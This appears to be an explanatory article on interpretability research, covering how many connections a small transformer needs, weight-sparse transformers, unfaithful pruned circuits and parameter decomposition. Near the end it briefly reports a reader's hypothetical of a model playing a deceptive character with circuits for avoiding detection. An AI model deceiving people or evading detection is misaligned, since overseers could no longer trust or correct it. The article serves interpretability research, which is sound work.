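Suppose sw is 0.5 and the model gives token j a probability of 20%. Then r is 0.921 and ln r is −0.082. Removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.082 when j is wrong and raises it by 0.418 when j is right, so the weight is helpful on average if j is right more than 16.4% of the time. Its helpfulness is 0.018 if j is right 20% of the time, and −0.082 if j is never right, as with "utions" after "IN".

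The value of 0.018 is close to the weight's effectiveness, 0.02, because when a model's probabilities are exactly right, the average change in loss from removing any weight equals the KL divergence between its predictions with and without that weight. KL divergence is never negative, so a weight can be harmful on average only if the model's predictions are wrong in some contexts.

Even the sign of a weight's helpfulness can be hard to measure, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. In the example where j is right 20% of the time, the change in loss has a standard deviation of 0.2, about 11 times its mean. The weight would have to act about 470 times before its expected effect reached 1.96 standard errors. If its source were active on one token in 10,000, that would take about 4.7 million tokens, and weaker weights would need far more. Turner and colleagues therefore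 measured helpfulness only for selected weights and random samples of weights, using a billion tokens for the random samples.

### Large weights are not always useful ones

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful and about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moves it far down the list and puts "T" and "E" at the top. The other top tokens are also upper-case and could plausibly follow "IN".

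Among all weights from "IN" to logits, the median size is about a third of the maximum, while the median effectiveness is about a ten-thousandth of the maximum. Effectiveness varies by ten orders of magnitude, with no gap or second peak that would separate strong weights from weak ones.

A weight's size is a better guide to whether it helps for some units than for others. A latent for Chinese text has its largest weights to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. A latent for the ends of French and other European words has its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens, and these are ineffective or harmful. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but some of this latent's most harmful weights still rank among the helpful ones.

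Large weights can also cancel. One latent is active on line breaks in code, yet its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. The direct input from each position is almost exactly opposite to the input through attention, so their sum is nearly constant. Negative weights from spaces and similar tokens matter more. Attention detects code on all of these tokens, and the negative weights stop the latent from responding to most of them, so it responds mainly to line breaks.

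To see whether these patterns hold more widely, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families, chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. Some moderately effective weights were helpful and others harmful, while the most effective were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times as high as any harmful one.

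### How many weights the model needs

The researchers then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats (the unit for losses that use natural logarithms).

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

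A loss increase of 0.01 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%, and an increase of 0.07 lowers it by about 7%. Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every stage. But keeping only 1% of the weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, hurt performance badly even with the better ranking.

This test might have left too many weights because effectiveness is an imperfect guide to which weights help. The researchers therefore measured the helpfulness of 7,765 weights chosen at random from the whole model, and 47.6% had a positive average. That figure alone is weak evidence because noise around zero would also make about half of the estimates positive. But tens of percent of the sample were still helpful when the researchers counted only weights whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

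The benefits were concentrated in far fewer weights. In the table, the number of weights assumes that the sample represents the whole model.

| Share of the total positive helpfulness | Share of weights needed | Number of weights | Compared with the original 2.9 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.43% | 8 million | 3 times |
| 99% | 13.6% | 45 million | 16 times |
| 100% | 47.6% | 158 million | 55 times |

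The model can reasonably be called sparse or dense, depending on whether one looks at the share of weights that matter or the number of them. Fewer than one in 40 weights provide 90% of the benefit, but the expansion created 331 million weights, so this small share still contains more numbers than the original model. For a single logit, 2.43% of the incoming connections would be about 720 on average. Turner and colleagues emphasise the absolute count and conclude that the model is still dense in this basis.

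The count covers every text the model might process, so it doesn't mean that each prediction has millions of causes. Only two of the 5,120 input units are active at any one position in a text, so most direct connections from tokens play no part in a given prediction. An explanation of one output could therefore be short, even though a complete description of the model is long.

The 2.43% share is also uncertain, because a random sample of 7,765 weights contains few of the strongest ones. On average, the sample would include only about one of the model's 43,000 strongest weights. If those 43,000 weights provide much of the benefit, the benefit could be more concentrated than the table shows.

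### How small an effect counts as negligible

Turner and colleagues also classified the weights by practical equivalence. To judge which effects are negligible, they compared the trained model with one that gives all 4,096 tokens the same probability. The uniform model has a loss of ln 4,096, or 8.32 nats, and the trained model improves on it by 4.94 nats. Dividing that improvement equally among all the virtual weights gives about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats per weight.

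Dividing the sampled weights with positive helpfulness into three groups shows how they compare with this amount:

| Weights | Share of sample | Share of positive helpfulness | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 2.4% | 90% | 46 times the even share |
| Next strongest | 11.2% | 9% | About equal to the even share |
| All other positive weights | 34.0% | 1% | 0.04 times the even share |

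If an effect has to exceed the even share to count, the proportion of weights that matter falls from 47.6% to somewhere between 2.4% and 13.6%, or between 8 and 45 million weights. A stricter cut-off would be a millionth of the total improvement, about 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ nats. The positive effects in the sample add up to only 1.44 × 10⁻⁴, so at most 29 of the 7,765 weights could reach this cut-off. That is less than 0.4%, or at most about 1.2 million weights in the whole model, fewer than the original number of parameters. (These calculations use the estimates themselves. Requiring the whole confidence interval to exceed the cut-off would lower the counts further.)

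The number of connections that matter therefore changes by a factor of more than 100 depending on how large an effect a researcher is willing to ignore. Small effects also add up. The middle group in the table provides 9% of the benefit, though its average member only just reaches the even share.

Adding up effects this way ignores interactions. Scaled up to the whole model, the sample's positive effects total about 6.1 nats and its negative effects about 0.5. The net effect, 5.6 or 5.7 nats, is somewhat more than the 4.94 nats the model gains overall. One reason to expect a mismatch is that the sum counts a signal passing through a latent twice, once for the weight into the latent and once for the weight out of it.

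### What one small model can show

The clearest evidence of interference in this study is the connection from "IN" to "utions". It doesn't depend on the transcoder, because it runs directly from a token to a logit, and the meaning of both is known. The overall counts are less reliable, because two of the six families of connections lead to latents and a third starts from them. Turner and colleagues found that several latents respond to more than one thing, and they suspect that the four attention heads also have mixed roles.

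The count of connections also omits the transcoder's error, which is whatever the MLP does that the transcoder misses. The researchers add this error back to the logits at every token, including in the pruned model, but don't assign it to any weight.

The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so more training might change which weights are helpful. When Olah and colleagues trained one of their toy models for longer, its interference weights became more structured. Larger transformers also have many layers and usually normalise their activations, so one unit can influence another along many more paths, and its influence depends on the input. The percentages and the total number of useful weights may therefore not hold for models that are larger or trained for longer.

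Repeating the measurements on a large model would take a great deal of compute, because a transcoder with 30 million latents has hundreds of trillions of possible connections between pairs of latents. Turner and colleagues therefore expect that researchers will still need measures that take less compute, such as ERA and TWERA.

### Whether another basis would be sparser

Turner and colleagues attribute the remaining density to their choice of units. Suppose each of 1,000 word-ending tokens makes each of 1,000 word-beginning tokens more likely. Describing this rule token by token takes a million weights, but with a single unit for "a word has just ended", it takes only 1,000 weights into the unit and 1,000 out of it. Their basis has no such unit between tokens and logits on the direct path, so it must represent every general rule about tokens as a large block of separate weights.

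This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet shown a basis in which this model is sparse. Without one, the results are equally consistent with a computation that consists of millions of small regularities. Language contains many of these, such as how often each word fragment follows each of the others. The explanation is also hard to refute, because a researcher who fails to find a sparse description can always suppose that a better basis exists. Turner and colleagues would count the search as a success if it found a basis in which researchers could discard the vast majority of weights as ineffective or harmful and understand the few that remain. One way to look for such a basis is to learn the units and their connections together, as in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*.

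The method of selecting weights may also matter. Turner and colleagues suspect that no other way of scoring the weights would do much better than theirs, but they base this on the effect of removing one weight at a time. Arora, Acharya and colleagues used Matryoshka attribution on their own version of the 128-feature toy model to learn which virtual weights to keep when many others are missing. For the same number of weights, the resulting network had a lower loss than networks whose weights were chosen by size, coactivation, ERA or TWERA. At some network sizes, its loss was even lower than the complete network's, because the method had removed harmful weights and kept interference weights that happened to help.

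The toy model has only 16,384 virtual weights, so this result doesn't show how far joint selection could reduce the transformer's 331 million. A pruned network that outperforms the original also computes something different from it. It may be a good guide to which connections help with the task, but it omits harmful connections that affect how the original model behaves.

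## Models trained or decomposed so that few parts act at once

If no known basis makes an ordinary network sparse, researchers can try to create sparsity. They can train a new network whose weights are mostly zero, or learn to split an ordinary network's weights into pieces so that each token needs only a few pieces.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix by absolute value and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix contained 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 and they kept two weights, 0.1 and 0.05 would become zero. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a single update made its absolute value larger than that of a kept weight. The share of nonzero weights fell gradually over the first half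 of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

This is the TopK rule of an SAE applied to weights, so the researchers chose the number of connections rather than discovering it. They could still find out whether each behaviour would then depend on a small, understandable part of the network.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or double quote to close a string, and searched for the smallest circuit that performs each task well. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, single coordinates of an attention head's queries, keys or values, and single coordinates that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

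Each node has a switch that is either on or off for all prompts and tokens. Switching a node off fixes its value at its average over the training data. The researchers train the switches to minimise

task loss + c × number of nodes switched on,

where c is the price of a node. A small change in a switch's parameter usually changes nothing, so they use the slope of a smooth sigmoid in place of the true gradient. The target loss is usually 0.15, at which the typical probability of the right token is about 86%.

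Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Some of this gap may come from measuring size in edges. If ten nodes take input from ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model with three connections per node has 30. The gap in node count could therefore be smaller.

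One of the simplest circuits, which closes strings, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron is active on any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first of these neurons to find where the string began, and copies the quote's type to the end of the string.

A more complex circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two in 100 tokens give only 0.02. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The researchers confirmed this in the complete model and found the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting how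 the complete model handles new inputs is stronger evidence for the circuit than a low loss after pruning, because the pruning did not optimise for such predictions. But the researchers examined only three tasks by hand, chosen because they seemed simple.

Sparsity also makes models less capable. At a fixed width, models with fewer nonzero weights have smaller circuits but a higher loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes circuits smaller and lowers the loss, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors work most efficiently on full blocks of numbers. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable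 dense ones.

### From sparse models to ordinary ones

The comparison between sparse and dense models shows that small circuits are enough for these tasks. But the two models have different weights and may work differently, so the result doesn't establish that an ordinary network uses small circuits.

To link sparse and dense models, the researchers trained each sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. They penalised translation errors during training. They also ran hybrid models, which start with layers from one model and finish with layers from the other, and trained the sparse model so that these hybrids reproduce the dense model's predictions.

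In a preliminary test, the researchers gave a four-layer dense model a prompt containing a string that opened with a double quote. They shifted the sparse model's coordinate for quote type towards its value for a single quote and translated the change into the dense model, whose probability of a single quote then rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. These tests show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model with the expected effect, but not that the dense model computes that direction through equally few connections.

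*Further training can also make an existing model sparser.* *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that such training made attention orders of magnitude sparser, and suggests that much of the computation in attention is redundant. But the original model may still have used many connections, even if the further-trained model can work with few.

### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

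Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model when choosing "he" or "she" for a named character, and in a task with two characters. When the choice was between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, so the result doesn't depend on counting edges.

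Drori then tested whether the pruned circuits work in the same way as the complete model, and found four kinds of failure.

- **A circuit for a nonsense task.** Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. About 30 nodes were enough for an accuracy above 95%, compared with about 10 for a similar loss on the real task.
- **A missing step.** In the complete model, an attention head looked back from the last token to the character's name. The pruned circuit had no queries or keys, so the same head attended to every token equally. It still worked because the circuit's value coordinates were active almost only on names.
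- **Nodes with new meanings.** One node in a pruned circuit distinguished questions from statements. In the complete model, its value at the end of a sentence did not.
- **Different behaviour on new prompts.** In the task with two characters, the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned using only pairs of opposite genders, so a circuit could rely on the first name or simply choose the opposite of the second name's gender.

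For the last test, Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. When both characters had the same gender, the complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero.

Normalisation helps explain how so few nodes can be enough, and it can make a dense cause look sparse. Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 to the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 5, and the final activation vector has length 10. After the model divides by the length, the value in this direction is 0.5. Two of these nodes add only 0.2, but if pruning also shrinks the vector to a length of 0.4, the value is still 0.5. When Drori fixed the divisors at their values in the complete model, circuits had to be much larger to reach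 the same accuracy. In the task with two characters, fixing the divisors improved behaviour on same-gender prompts in one model but made it worse in a smaller one.

Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The experiment also used zero ablation, while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Zero ablation gave smaller circuits in Drori's models, but Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter on the post reported that zero ablation had generally produced larger circuits in their own experiments.

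Some of the failures therefore may not apply to the original circuits, but mean ablation is not a strict test either. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a stricter test, which gives each supposedly irrelevant node values it takes on other text. In their early experiments, this test was much harder for circuits to pass.

In another reply, a researcher working on parameter decomposition reported similar problems there. In a large network, a pruning method can produce almost any output by choosing which of many opposing effects to remove. For example, if four nodes contribute 3, 2, −1 and −4, the output is 0. Removing the two negative nodes raises it to 5, so the other two look like a circuit for a behaviour that the model doesn't have. The researcher proposed using an adversary, an optimiser that selects which of the discarded nodes to actually remove, to do the most damage. In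 this example, it would leave both negative nodes in place, and the output would return to 0.

### Splitting an ordinary network's weights

Parameter decomposition leaves the network unchanged and describes its weights as a sum of pieces. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of a first piece with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and a second piece with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The matrix turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4). The first piece produces all of this output, because the second turns (1, 1) into zero. For the input (1, −1), the second piece produces all of the output. If every input lies along one of these two directions, each input uses only one of the two pieces, even though it uses all four entries of the matrix.

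Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three aims for such a decomposition:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few pieces as possible.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

Without the last aim, one could treat the whole network as a single piece. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, took too much compute and was very sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more scalable method that uses random ablations to test which pieces the network needs for a given input. Both papers mainly studied toy models.

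Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a complete small language model. The researchers, most of the lead authors being at the company Goodfire, call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each term uvᵀ is a subcomponent, which reads the activation along the direction v and writes along the direction u. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small. The method works as follows:

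1. A second network reads the model's activations and gives every subcomponent an importance, g, between 0 and 1 at each token.
2. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask between g and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1.
3. It runs the model with these masks and measures the KL divergence from the original predictions. It draws some masks at random, and uses gradient ascent to find others that make the divergence as large as possible.
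4. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the second network to reduce the divergence, with penalties on the importances, on how often each subcomponent is important, and on the size of Δ.

The penalty on importances favours explanations with few parts per token, as an SAE's penalty does. VPD's masks limit how far the method can go to satisfy it. Without them, the method could create a separate piece for every training text, much as a large enough SAE could devote one latent to every example. The masks can switch on the pieces for other texts in any combination, which would ruin the output.

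The frequency penalty is meant to prevent a subcomponent from combining unrelated functions. If two subcomponents write along the same direction u but read along v₁ and v₂, they can be merged into a single subcomponent, u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ. The penalty grows slightly faster than linearly with frequency, so two subcomponents that are each important on 1% of tokens receive a smaller total penalty than one that is important on 2%.

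### How many subcomponents a token needs

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 weight matrices, leaving out the embeddings. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 had non-negligible average importance. The model needs an average of 205 of these per token, or 2.1%.

Each subcomponent of an attention matrix consists of 1,536 numbers, and each subcomponent of an MLP matrix consists of 3,840, so 205 subcomponents contain 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers. All 9,972 contain 15 to 38 million, about as many as the original matrices. The description is therefore much shorter for one token than for the whole model, as with the one-layer transformer's virtual weights.

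The number of subcomponents in use seems to depend little on how many the researchers allow. When they ran the method with half, twice and four times as many available, the number in use stayed about the same. Transcoders, by contrast, used more latents as their dictionaries grew. This makes the number of subcomponents in use less arbitrary than the number of latents in an SAE.

The next table shows how well parts of the decomposition predict text. The last column gives the share of its original training compute that the model itself had used when it reached the same loss.

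| Subcomponents kept, without Δ | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing every subcomponent with zero importance on a given token raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 20%. Together, these subcomponents therefore still contribute something. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the nearly binary importances with graded ones, so that one decomposition could give both short, rough descriptions and longer, more accurate ones.

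Masks chosen to cause harm do far more damage with the same supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for such masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so the worst masks make the model assign high probability to the wrong tokens.

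Complete robustness may not be the right goal, because an adversary can also exploit interference. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents have nothing to do with a prediction, but superposition gives each a random effect of +0.01 or −0.01 on it. Removing them all typically changes the output by about 0.3, but keeping only the 500 or so with positive effects changes it by about 5. Requiring robustness against a strict adversary would therefore force researchers to count all 1,000 as causes. Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how strong the adversary should be, though they think their decomposition should be more robust than it is.

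They also compared VPD with transcoders. With the usual training for each method, VPD gave a lower loss for the same number of active units. Its loss was no longer consistently lower when they matched the training objectives, though its results depended less on which objective they used for the test.

### Six subcomponents or 150

Random and adversarial masks greatly increase the number of subcomponents that a single prediction seems to depend on. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction, counting a subcomponent separately at each token. They found six without the masks and 150 with them.

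| Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with the rest removed | Probability with adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two readable paths, one that carries information about the princess's gender to the word "lost" and another that detects the verb and favours a pronoun. But they give "her" a higher probability than the complete model does, because they leave out the computations that favour other words. The pattern was the same for closing an angle bracket, where the two searches found 14 and 158 subcomponents.

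The researchers think that circuits found by learning masks without an adversary will generally have this problem. When the rest is absent, their larger set pushes the probability of "her" to 1.000, but an adversary can still lower it to 0.443, so the size of that set is not a final count either. The 150 subcomponents are also not 150 independent causes, since a signal that passes through several layers involves several of them.

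The small set still identifies a few strong influences and predicts "her" after "The lady lost", but its size is a poor estimate of how much of the model the prediction depends on.

Since subcomponents are parts of the original weights, researchers can also edit them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output direction of a subcomponent that is important at the start of emoticons, and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behaviour with fewer side effects, and the researchers had chosen the task because it looked easy to isolate, so the result is a modest test of the method.

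### Mechanisms that act on almost every token

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise it would have no separable parts. In an online discussion of the work, a reader objected that the most important mechanisms may be useful on many tokens. The reader gave the example of a model that plays a deceptive character, whose circuits for avoiding detection might be rarely active on ordinary text but active much of the time after further training.

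A researcher replied that VPD can find parts that are important on almost every token. In the second of the model's four layers, one query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%. Together they make several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while ablating most other query subcomponents barely changed the average attention. VPD can therefore represent the kind of constantly active feature that SAEs learn as dense latents.

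The reply conceded that the method would have difficulty separating many circuits in the same layer if all of them acted on every token. For example, the earlier matrix is the sum of the two pieces described above, but it is also the sum of a piece with rows (3, 1) and (0, 0) and a piece with rows (0, 0) and (1, 3). If inputs lie along (1, 1) or (1, −1), the original pair is better, because each input needs only one of its pieces. But if every input is a mixture of the two directions, each input generally needs both pieces of whichever pair is used, so the penalties on importance and frequency do not favour either pair.

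The method can still separate two frequent mechanisms if each sometimes acts without the other, because splitting them correctly lowers the training loss. It is unknown whether training would produce that split in a real model. The frequency penalty could also divide a general mechanism into rarer parts when the masks allow it. A low number of subcomponents per token therefore partly reflects what the method favours. Decomposing a copy of the network with randomised weights would help show how much of it comes from what the network learned.
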